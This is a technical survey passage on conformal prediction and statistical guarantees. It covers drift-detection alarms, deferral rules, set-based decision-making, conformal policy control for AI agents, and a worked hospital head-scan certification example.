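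A running system may never receive the outcomes of some of its predictions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers systems that receive an outcome only when they request it, and controls both the expected coverage and the expected rate of requests. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers systems that cannot track every prediction still awaiting its outcome, and gives a method for choosing which ones to track and for how long.

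A long-run average guarantee offers little protection if a single miss can be catastrophic, because the method enlarges its prediction sets only after the miss. Lowering α does not solve this: with α at one in a million and a step of 0.01, one miss pushes the level so far below zero that roughly the next million sets contain every possible answer. The method is better suited to errors that are frequent but survivable.

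### Adjusting the caution of actions

A robot doesn't need to know where every pedestrian will be, only how to avoid hitting one. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the same kind of update to the robot's caution instead of a prediction set. Let λₜ be the caution setting, with higher values more cautious, and let ℓₜ be the loss after the action, between zero and one. The update is

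λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where η is the step size. A loss above α makes the next action more cautious, and a loss below α makes it less so.

With prediction sets, there is always a safe option, which is to return every answer. Actions have no such universal option, so Lekeufack and colleagues assume that one exists. If the caution setting stays at or above some value λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds must be at most α, whatever the world does. The allowance of K rounds is there because even a very cautious robot may need time to change course. Under this assumption, the setting can never rise above λ_safe + Kη, and adding up the updates gives

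average loss after *t* rounds ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K) / t.

With a starting setting of 0, a safe value of 1, η = 0.1 and K = 5, the average loss after 1,000 rounds exceeds α by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on drone video of a busy crossing. A robot had to cross while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. They compared their controller with two fixed planners and with a planner that used adaptive conformal inference to predict where people would go and avoided those areas.

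| Planner | Time to cross | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | yes |
| Prediction sets, step 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Fixed high caution | never | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | no |

The controller with the large step did well, but this was only one crossing in one video. Every planner in the table met the target for average distance, including the three that hit someone. To prevent collisions, an engineer needs a loss that measures them and a bound on each individual loss, which a bound on the average can't provide.

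The assumption that a safe setting exists can also fail. When the prediction sets left no free path, the robot stood still, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. Stopping may be even less safe for a car on a motorway. An engineer has to establish by other means whether a safe setting exists, because that depends on the vehicle and its surroundings.

### Alarms that an engineer can check at any time

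Adapting keeps a system running while its model gets worse, but at some point an engineer has to step in. Repeating an ordinary test as results come in can signal when, but each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. If weekly tests on separate data each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 weeks is 63%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes.

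Betting avoids this problem. As in the betting bound for risk control, a gambler bets against a hypothesis, here that the system is safe, starting with a wealth of 1. Each new case multiplies the wealth by an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis is true, whatever happened in earlier cases. The gambler may use past cases to choose the next bet. If the system is safe, no bet is profitable on average, and Ville's inequality states that

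P(the wealth ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches *c*. The expected wealth is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching *c* is *p*, those outcomes contribute at least *pc* to the expected wealth, so *p* is at most 1/*c*. The bound covers the whole life of the system, so the engineer can check the wealth after every case without weakening the guarantee.

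Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 1% and the engineer wants to detect a rise to about 3%. A suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 3 after a failure and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after a success. At a failure rate of 1%, the expected factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1, and at lower rates it is smaller. The engineer raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 100. Five failures in the first 48 cases are enough, since 3⁵ is 243 and 43 successes reduce it to 101.

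| True failure rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | at most a 1% chance of ever raising the alarm |
| 2% | alarm after about 2,500 cases on average |
| 3% | about 380 |
| 10% | about 55 |

The guarantee requires only that each case's chance of failure, given the earlier cases, is at most 1%. The cases don't have to be independent or equally risky. A storm that raises the chance to 20% for an hour violates this condition, even if the yearly average is below 1%.

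At failure rates between 1% and about 1.8%, the wealth tends to shrink, and this bet may never detect the problem. The engineer can divide the initial stake among several bets aimed at different failure rates, which keeps the guarantee but delays the alarm a little. A long good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases at a failure rate of 0.5%, the wealth is typically below a millionth of the initial stake, and recovering takes about 1,100 further cases at a rate of 3%. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by starting a new bet with every case and raising the alarm when the bets' combined wealth reaches *c*. Its guarantee is weaker, because the average time to a false alarm is at least *c* cases, but a false alarm becomes likely if the system runs long enough.

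An alarm that works by betting on failures cannot go off before the first failure. If that failure could be catastrophic, the engineer has to monitor something more common, such as near misses, and show that it gives warning of the catastrophe.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many distribution shifts do no harm, and people would soon ignore a system that raised an alarm for each one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only if the risk rises by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper bound on the original risk from a held-out sample and a lower bound on the average risk in use. The lower bound remains valid however often they check it. They raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. For independent data and bounded losses, the chance of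 ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, even if the distribution keeps drifting.

They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the alterations, only moving the digit within the image consistently did enough harm to raise the alarm, although it looks like the mildest change to people. In another test, they monitored prediction sets for small photographs with a tolerance of five points, and only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised the alarm.

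The method needs true labels, though they can arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this kind of monitoring. The method also averages risk over all cases since the first day of use, so it can be slow to detect a later rise in errors. If a system has an error rate of 2% for 10,000 cases and then 10%, its average exceeds 7% only after another 16,700 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each case, but this again guarantees only a bound on the average time to a false alarm.

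*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on nonconformity scores instead of failures. For each new case, it computes *p*, the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, and a gambler cannot expect to profit by betting on it. A simple bet from Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2(1 − *p*), so an unusually large score with *p* = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.9.

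On its own, such a bet also detects harmless shifts, so WATCH runs a second bet on only the inputs. When the second bet detects a change, WATCH reweights the calibration scores with an estimated likelihood ratio, as in the correction for covariate shift, and continues the main bet with the new weights. If the main bet still raises an alarm, either the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct or the relation between inputs and answers has changed. An alarm without any sign of a change in the inputs suggests that the relation has changed.

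In a test on medical spending data, a harmless shift in the inputs triggered an alarm from the standard bet but not from WATCH. Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets and measured the average number of cases until the alarm over 200 runs. They set the allowed chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, tracking misses |
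|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Tracking misses is slower partly because it has to allow for uncertainty about the original miss rate. When the only requirement was that both methods average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, most of the difference disappeared: 102 cases against 111 for medical spending, 156 against 154 for bicycle hire, and 143 against 193 for superconductors.

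WATCH is faster, but its alarms are less directly linked to harm. It bets on unusually small scores as well as large ones, so an improvement in the model's accuracy could also raise an alarm. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are right. Early versions of the paper omitted a necessary assumption, that a new data point may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that their experiments are unaffected.

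Other monitors test more specific properties. Farran's monitor checks where each outcome falls within the model's predicted distribution. On a synthetic benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives but took much longer to detect local drift. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors whether a credit model still separates risky loans from safe ones as strongly as its estimates imply, regardless of the overall default rate.

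Results can be far worse on real data than on benchmarks. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), change detectors applied to real forecast streams raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. Switching detectors did not help, which suggests that the data violated the assumptions behind the guarantee. The system's automatic response to the alarms did harm, and the measured benefit came from a robust way of updating the forecasts that had no guarantee. The paper recommends running the monitor on clean data before relying on it, counting its alarms and checking whether the data points depend on each other. It also notes that no available detector comes with a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is false.

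## Turning guarantees into decisions

A doctor who receives the set "pneumonia or COVID-19" still has to choose a treatment. Error bounds and prediction sets limit how often a model is wrong, but choosing an action also requires information that calibration data do not contain, especially how much harm each mistake would do.

### Answering only the clear cases

The simplest rule is to let the model answer when it is confident and pass other cases to a person. With conformal prediction, the system can answer if the prediction set contains one label and defer if it contains several.

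Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, built such a system, TRUECAM, for microscope slides of lung tumours. It distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two types of cancer that need different treatment. It screens out slides unlike those in its training data, ignores ambiguous patches of the remaining slides and then uses conformal prediction to return one cancer type or both. The researchers used 941 slides from one American collection and 1,306 from another, plus 631 slides of other cancers to test the screening.

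On the first collection, TRUECAM reduced the error rate of an older image classifier by 72% with an error target of 5%, and by 93.8% with a target of 1%. At the 5% target, the number of misdiagnosed patients fell from 14 to fewer than four, and the system deferred about 15 patients to a pathologist. The original classifier was right for 84.3% of patients, so its 14 errors imply a test group of about 90, and TRUECAM deferred roughly one in six of them. Some of the improvement came from changing the network, which alone raised accuracy to 87.5% and would leave about 11 errors among 90 patients. With newer general-purpose pathology models, the system needed fewer deferrals to reach the same target.

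When half the slides showed other cancers, the original models often labelled those slides as lung cancer. TRUECAM screened them out and maintained its error rate on the rest. But the conformal guarantee does not cover the screening, so other kinds of unfamiliar slides might get through.

The 5% target covers all patients, including those the system defers, so the error rate among definite answers can be higher. A set that contains both cancer types cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall among the patients who get a single answer. If the sets miss the true type for 5% of all patients, 6% of the definite answers are wrong when the system defers one patient in six, and 10% are wrong when it defers half.

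To control the error rate among the answered cases, an engineer has to calibrate on similar cases. This is easy if the confidence cut-off was fixed in advance, because the engineer can use the calibration cases that pass it. It is harder if the calibration data also determine the cut-off, because the cut-off then depends on the calibration cases but not on the new one, so the cases that pass are no longer exchangeable. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) restores exchangeability by including the new case's confidence when computing the cut-off, which does not require the case's label. For example, to answer at least 80% of cases with 1,000 calibration cases, the method sets the cut-off at the 801st highest of the 1,001 confidence values. It then applies conformal risk control to the calibration cases that pass. The calculation has to be repeated for every new case.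 A faster version reuses one cut-off and gives a high-confidence guarantee instead, and it performed almost identically on two benchmark datasets.

Neither version limits errors on the deferred cases, which tend to be the hardest. Suppose a system answers 80% of cases with a 2% error rate, and people get 15% of the rest wrong. The overall error rate is then 4.6%, and about two-thirds of the errors are human. An engineer therefore needs to measure people's accuracy on deferred cases, since it may be much higher on ordinary ones.

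Robots can defer in a similar way. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues had a language model propose several plans for an instruction and used conformal prediction to discard the implausible ones. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, two plans may remain, and the robot then asks a person which bowl is meant. If the situations are exchangeable with the calibration examples and people always pick the right plan when it is among the options, the robot chooses correctly at least at the target rate.

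### Choosing an action from a prediction set

Sometimes nobody is available to take over, or the person who takes over also needs a rule for choosing an action. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study a cautious rule, which chooses the action whose worst outcome across the answers in the set is least bad. If the set contains the true answer, the actual outcome can be no worse than this. A set with 90% coverage therefore gives a limit on harm that holds for at least 90% of patients, averaged over all patients.

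The following costs come from a chest X-ray test in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026).

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

For the set {pneumonia, COVID-19}, the worst-case loss is 100 for no action, 70 for antibiotics, 70 for quarantine and 3 for more tests. The rule selects more tests because they have the smallest worst-case loss, although they are not the best choice for either disease alone.

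Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 50%, this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee to a user who sees only the set and wants a cost limit that holds with probability 1 − α. They also prove that even a user who knew the whole distribution could achieve the best such limits by applying the rule to suitably designed sets. The design has to take the costs into account, because sets designed only to be small may mix conditions that need opposite treatments.

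The rule ignores everything outside the set. For the set {normal}, it chooses no action at a worst cost of zero, even if missing a disease would cost 100 or 100,000. Wang and Dobriban correct this by minimising the worst expected cost. For a given action, let *I* be the highest cost inside the set and *O* the highest cost outside it. If the set misses with probability at most α, the expected cost is at most

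I + α·max(0, O − I).

With α = 10% and the set {normal}, the bound for no action is 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The loss from more tests is 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 otherwise, so their bound is 6 and the decision is now to order tests. With α = 5%, the bound for no action is 5 and the decision is to send the patient home. The decision switches at α = 6%.

The formula assumes that the set misses the true label with probability at most α for this particular patient, which distribution-free methods cannot guarantee in general. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and test their rule with ordinary conformal sets instead. Over 20 random splits of the X-ray data, their rule and Kiyani and colleagues' rule performed similarly when the penalties for severe mistakes were a tenth of those in the table. With the table's penalties, the losses of Kiyani and colleagues' rule rose sharply as α increased,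 while the new rule stayed stable and made almost no critical mistakes, such as leaving a sick patient untreated.

A third rule used the model's calibrated probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. With the milder losses, it had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes. With the higher losses, its average loss was about the same as that of Wang and Dobriban's method. Probabilities contain information that sets discard. If an X-ray is 99% likely to be normal, sending the patient home has an expected loss of about 1, well below the loss assigned to tests. The set {normal} is the same whether that probability is 99% or 90%. Using the probabilities directly is therefore better if they are accurate, while the set-based rules offer some protection if they are not.

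### Does average coverage answer anyone's question?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has questioned whether prediction sets are useful for decisions at all. Jessica Hullman summarises his main objections in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* A patient wants to know about their own diagnosis, but the guarantee holds only on average over patients and calibration sets. People also act on predictions, which can change the data and break exchangeability. Finally, Recht argues that when a bad action can be corrected later, a single best prediction followed by corrections is nearly optimal, so the accuracy of the prediction set hardly matters.

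In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, John Cherian discusses the average over calibration sets and partly agrees with Recht. With 100 calibration cases and α = 10%, using the 90th smallest score gives an average coverage of 89.1%, and the conformal correction raises this to 90.1%. But coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so chance differences between the sets affect coverage more than the correction does. Cherian finds the correction most valuable for small α and small calibration sets. With α = 1% and 100 cases, it reduces the average miss rate from 2% to 1%. For larger sets, Cherian considers the choice of score and the use of held-out data more important than the exact guarantee.

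An engineer can address this part of the objection by using the Beta distribution to choose a stricter threshold, which gives a guarantee for the calibration set being used. The average over patients is harder to avoid. Hullman points out that Recht overlooks methods that calibrate separately for each class or group, but even these methods do not give a guarantee for an individual patient.

Some decision-makers do need an average, however. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, or a regulator deciding whether to approve it, has to know how often it will fail across the population. Recht's objection is much stronger for the doctor, who is asking about one patient, than for the hospital.

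The argument about later corrections depends on the stakes. A wrong diagnosis can often be revised, but the remaining treatments may be worse than those available at the start. In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman adds that a single large decision may depend heavily on uncertainty. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the two-party vote, with Gaussian errors and a standard deviation of three points, the best single prediction is a loss, but the candidate has a 37% chance of winning.

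Hullman accepts that acting on predictions can change the data, but argues that a prediction set can be useful even if its guarantee fails. The set may remind a hurried doctor of a disease they would have overlooked, or distract them with irrelevant ones. Only experiments can settle which effect is stronger.

### What people do with prediction sets

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, show why it is hard to predict how prediction sets will affect decisions. A user who knows only what the model knows can use calibrated probabilities to find the action with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set does not rank its members, so two sensible users can draw different conclusions from it. Suppose diseases A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains B and C. One user keeps 5% for A and divides the rest in proportion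 to the priors, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%. Another rules out A and gives B and C 50% each. If A is deadly, the first user may order a test for it and the second will not.

Interviews and experiments suggest that some people form their own judgement and then check whether the prediction set contains it, while others read the set first and consider only its members. Clinicians in one interview study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

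A later post by Hullman describes an experiment in which Hullman's research group tested conformal prediction sets on an image-labelling task. Participants labelled pictures with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten answers or with a 95% conformal set. They saw the model's confidence in each top answer, but not in the answers in the conformal sets. Some pictures resembled the training data, and others had been altered to differ from it.

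On familiar pictures, the sets offered little advantage over the other displays and lowered accuracy for some kinds of picture. On altered pictures, people were slightly more accurate with sets than with the top answer or the top ten, even though the sets were long, averaging about 17 labels for easy altered pictures and 61 for hard ones. People were generally less accurate than the model alone, though in a few cases people with its help did better.

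These results do not show that the guarantee itself helped, because the sets may have helped only by containing the right label more often. For the altered pictures, the right label was in 95% of the sets and 83% of the top-ten lists, and the top answer was right 70% of the time. The sets' coverage also stayed at its target, so the experiment did not test what happens when people rely on a guarantee that has failed.

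Cresswell and colleagues' *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) made a closer comparison in a preregistered randomised trial. One of the researchers reports in a comment on Hullman's first post that people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This suggests that varying the size helps, perhaps because people can infer from a short set that a case is easy. The two trials are compatible, since Hullman's group compared conformal sets against lists that also showed the model's confidence.

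In a further experiment, Straitouri and Rodriguez (2023) found that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from within the model's prediction set. This restriction stops people from overruling a good model by mistake, but it also guarantees an error whenever the set omits the right answer. It would be a poor rule for a doctor who has examined the patient and learned something that was not in the model's input.

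Hullman calls the group's task low-stakes and a little contrived. Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions, but access to physicians is hard to get. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it counts a missed melanoma and a missed rash equally. The experiments show that sets can help people label things, but are weak evidence about treatment decisions.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from an old one

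Recht's point that actions change the data applies most directly to systems that choose their own actions. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Suppose a company has an AI agent with an acceptably safe old policy and an untested new policy that should perform better. Data from the old policy do not directly show how often the new one will cause harm.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the fact that the agent knows how likely each policy is to take each action. If the environment stays the same, this is the only difference between the old data and the new. The risk of the new policy is therefore

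E_new[loss] = E_old[(π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)) · loss],

where π(a | x) is the probability of action *a* in situation *x*. This is the likelihood-ratio weighting used for covariate shift, applied here to actions.

If an engineer uses this formula to estimate the risk of many candidate policies and deploys the least conservative one that appears safe, the selection favours policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate. Conformal policy control includes this selection step in its calibration.

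1. Run the old policy and record its actions and losses. Use some of the data to train the new policy and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For a cap β, define a policy between the two, with probabilities proportional to min(π_new, β·π_old). A very small β gives the old policy and a very large one gives the new policy.
3. Start with the smallest β and increase it. At each value, compute the weighted average of the calibration losses, adding one imaginary case with the largest possible loss and the largest weight. Stop before this average exceeds α.
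4. In use, draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min(1, β·π_old/π_new). If it is rejected, draw again.

Suppose an agent can take action A, B or C. A and B are always harmless, but C breaks a safety rule half the time, and the agent does not know this.

| Policy | A | B | C | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| New | 10% | 20% | 70% | 35% |
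| Capped, β = 0.75 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 10% |

With a tolerance of 10% and unlimited data, the search would stop at β = 0.75. With 200 typical calibration cases, the imaginary case raises the estimate at that cap to 10.9%, so the search stops at about 0.67 instead. To follow the policy with β = 0.75, the agent accepts every A or B it draws but only 11% of the Cs, so it needs 2.7 draws per action on average. This step doesn't require the total probability over all actions, which would be impossible to compute for a language model with countless possible answers. The company can also change α later without retraining either policy.

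The usual proof of conformal risk control does not apply, because the risk need not rise steadily with β. Prinster and colleagues instead prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points. The proof also needs the policy to change smoothly with β. The cap ensures this by design, so the engineer does not have to assume that the environment responds smoothly.

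The exact weights require too much computation when the data come from several rounds of policies, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the earlier policies by a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The theorem assumes exact weights, so the evidence for the practical version is partly experimental.

The medical experiment tested a related method that chooses a filter setting rather than a policy. Like Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, this one removed claims from a model's answers, here GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. But the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can rise as the filter becomes more cautious. The method starts at the most cautious setting, tries progressively less cautious ones, and stops at the first failure. Over 25 random splits, the average share of false claims stayed within every target tested. The method also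 retained at least as many true claims as learn-then-test and a version of conformal risk control adapted to losses that can rise with caution.

Policy control was first tested on active learning, in which a model chooses which data to learn from next. The three datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Without restrictions, the learner preferred the records it was most uncertain about, many of which the researchers had defined as forbidden. Policy control kept violations at the target of α = 20% while the model's predictions improved. In some cases, its predictions became more accurate than the unrestricted learner's, possibly because the unrestricted learner wasted effort on forbidden records.

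The "biomolecular" experiment used artificial test functions that imitate protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and some sequences counted as impossible to make. Without control, the share of impossible sequences soon exceeded 80%. Policy control kept it near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control. This is useful in a laboratory, where an impossible design wastes a test, but a 60% limit is far looser than any safety requirement.

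The guarantee depends on three assumptions that an engineer has to defend.

- The old policy must have a risk of at most α. Prinster and colleagues note that any existing policy will do if the user accepts its risk, but somebody still has to establish that risk. For a tolerance of one in a million, this takes millions of cases, as with any other test.
- The environment must stay the same. If users learn to exploit the new policy, or start asking it different questions, the old data no longer represent them.
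- The agent must be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies. This is possible for a language model's text, but not for a person whose decisions the agent is meant to replace.

The old policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old policy almost never takes an action, the cap keeps that action rare in the new policy too, so the method suits gradual improvement better than a completely new way of acting. Conformal decision theory does not need data from a safe policy, but it corrects the agent only after losses have occurred.

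### Treating only people who are unlikely to be harmed

An average loss can hide harm to individuals. Suppose a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Treating everyone improves the average outcome, but many doctors would refuse. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) instead limits the probability that the system treats a person who would have been better off without treatment.

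As with any individual treatment effect, nobody can observe this harm directly, but for yes-or-no outcomes the data limit how common it can be. A patient harmed by a drug would have recovered without it but does not recover with it. If 95% of similar patients recover with the drug, it can harm at most 5% of them. If only 10% recover without the drug, it can harm at most 10%, even if half fail to recover with it. Jin and Egami use whichever group, treated or untreated, gives the tighter limit for a given kind of patient. They count every patient in that group who could have been harmed as harmed, compute a conformal p-value for the new patient, and recommend treatment only if the p-value is at most α.

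For randomised trials, where the treatment probabilities are known, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any model of the outcomes, if new patients come from the same population. With ordinary medical records, the engineer has to assume that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Even then, the guarantee holds only approximately in large samples, and it requires a good model of either the treatment choices or the outcomes. Jin and Egami also applied the method to AI conversations designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. These conversations may help some people and backfire on others.

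This does not contradict the impossibility result for individual treatment effects. Jin and Egami do not estimate how much a treatment would help a patient, and with only two possible outcomes the uncertainty cannot be infinite.

Conformal policy control limits an observable loss and can adapt over several rounds, but it needs a safe policy to start from. Conformal policy learning compares treatment with no treatment for the same person, which requires data on both. It limits the harm rate among everyone the system considers, including those it does not treat. With α = 5%, a system that treats one person in ten could harm half of the people it treats and still meet the guarantee. A doctor who wants to protect the treated patients would need a limit on the harm rate among them.

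## Applying the methods in a real safety argument

A safety argument is a case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Statistical guarantees can supply some of that evidence if the engineers make the important decisions before they see the results. In an invented example, software in the emergency departments of three hospitals examines head scans and sends each patient to an urgent or a routine queue. Radiologists read urgent scans within minutes and routine ones within hours.

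### From a named harm to a certificate

The harm to prevent is a patient with bleeding in the brain waiting in the routine queue. The hospitals decide that this may happen to at most 2% of patients with a bleed, and they want 95% confidence that the limit holds. They don't set the limit as 2% of all scanned patients because, if 5% of those patients have a bleed, the software could then miss up to 40% of the bleeds. The hospitals also limit the urgent queue to 20% of patients, because the software could otherwise meet the first limit by marking every scan urgent.

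For software that returns a number, such as the volume of a bleed, the harm could be an error larger than a set limit. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to estimate the probability of such an error. It proves that, under weak assumptions, the estimate is not lower than the true probability.

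The engineers next choose to count patients rather than scans as independent units, because several scans of one patient tend to succeed or fail together. If 600 patients have four scans each and the correlation between a patient's results is 0.8, the 2,400 scans contain only as much information as about 700 independent scans (2,400/(1 + 3 × 0.8)). The engineers therefore use only each patient's first scan, the one that determines how long the patient waits. Repeat scans go straight to the urgent queue, and the certificate does not cover them.

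Calibration requires at least 149 patients with bleeds, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. With only 149, the patient with the lowest estimated probability of a bleed would set the threshold, and one unusual case could lower it enough to fill the urgent queue. The hospitals choose 600 for calibration and another 600 for the test. Finding 1,200 patients with bleeds means scanning about 24,000 people, which takes seven months because the three hospitals together scan 40,000 a year.

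Before collecting these data, the engineers freeze the model, the program that prepares the scans and the rule for deciding who had a bleed. They also write down the analysis and the conditions for passing. The software then runs in the background without affecting anyone's care. Two radiologists read every scan independently, and staff check the records a month later for bleeds that both overlooked.

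The engineers set the threshold at the third-lowest probability among the 600 calibration patients. This threshold misses two of those patients and has a 91% chance of passing the test, which allows six misses, but it makes the urgent queue longer than the seventh-lowest probability would. The seventh-lowest would miss six calibration patients, which is still few enough, because a system with a true miss rate of 2% would miss six or fewer only 4.4% of the time. However, it would have only a 50% chance of passing the test. It passes if the seventh-lowest probability among the test patients is at least as high, which is as likely as not for two interchangeable samples of the same size.

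If we knew the data were i.i.d., calibration alone would justify the 2% limit. The test checks that assumption and the software around the model. It uses patients who arrived after the calibration period, so a change of scanner or a programming error may show up as extra misses. Suppose the software misses three of the 600 and sends 17% of all patients to the urgent queue. It passes, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its miss rate is 1.3%.

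The certificate names the three hospitals, the scanners, the software version and the dates. It lapses if any of the following happens:

- someone changes the model, the threshold or the preparation of the scans;
- a hospital replaces a scanner or changes its scanning procedure;
- a fourth hospital adopts the software, or doctors start using it for children;
- the monitoring raises an alarm;
- twelve months pass.

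The limit on misses concerns only patients who have a bleed, so a rise in the number of bleeds does not void it, but a change in the kind of bleed does, for example if an ageing population brings more small, old bleeds that are hard to see. Radiologists eventually read every routine scan, so the hospitals can count the software's misses while it is in use. But a radiologist who trusts the queue may read routine scans less carefully and overlook the same bleeds as the software, so the hospitals have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without knowing how the software queued them. If the certificate lapses, the software goes back to running in the background until the engineers have recalibrated and retested it.

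### Common mistakes

- Tuning on the calibration or test data. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the software on the same test patients, and each version has a true miss rate just above 2%. If the results are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one version passes.
- Counting patients more than once. If the 600 test records came from 150 patients with four identical results each, a system with a 2% miss rate would pass 20% of the time instead of 4.4%. If patients in the test data also appear in the training data, the model may recognise them, and the test will overstate its accuracy on new patients.
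- Choosing α after seeing the results. With eight misses in 600, the upper bound is 2.4%, so the software fails at 2% but would pass at 2.5%. The bound is still correct, but the limit now reflects what the software can do instead of how much harm the hospitals accept. If the engineers choose the threshold in the same way, they will favour one that the calibration patients happened to flatter, and the stated confidence no longer applies.
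- Relying on poor labels. If radiologists overlook 3% of bleeds and the software misses all of these too, its true miss rate can be almost 5% when the measured rate is 2%. The opposite error fills the urgent queue, because a few healthy patients labelled as having bleeds can push the threshold far down.
- Updating the model without recalibrating. Suppose a new version ranks patients exactly as before but halves every probability. Measures based on ranking do not change, yet with the old threshold the software now misses every patient whose old probability was less than twice the threshold.
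- Leaving out difficult cases. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, compares two imaginary skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model. One rejects more photographs as too poor to use and therefore seems more accurate, although some of those photographs may be good pictures of hard cases. FDA suggests repeating the analysis with every rejected case counted as an error.
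- Reading an average guarantee as a statement about one patient. The 2% is an average, so the software could still miss half of all small bleeds if these are rare. Nor does a patient in the routine queue have a 2% chance of a bleed. Among 10,000 patients with 500 bleeds, at most ten bleeds would be among the 8,000 or more routine patients, or about 0.1%.

Specialists make the last mistake too. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that presents conformal prediction as providing "personalized measures of uncertainty". She also finds papers that treat the nonconformity score as a detector of unfamiliar patients, or describe protection against distribution shift as if it needed no further assumptions.

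### Combining guarantees across parts and steps

Most systems have several parts, each with its own error rate. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of them fails:

P(at least one failure) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T.

The sum counts an occasion once for every part that fails, so it can be too high but never too low. The bound therefore needs no assumption about whether failures are independent. It also applies to confidence levels. If the hospitals establish their limits on missed bleeds and on the urgent queue with 95% confidence each, the union bound gives only 90% confidence that both hold.

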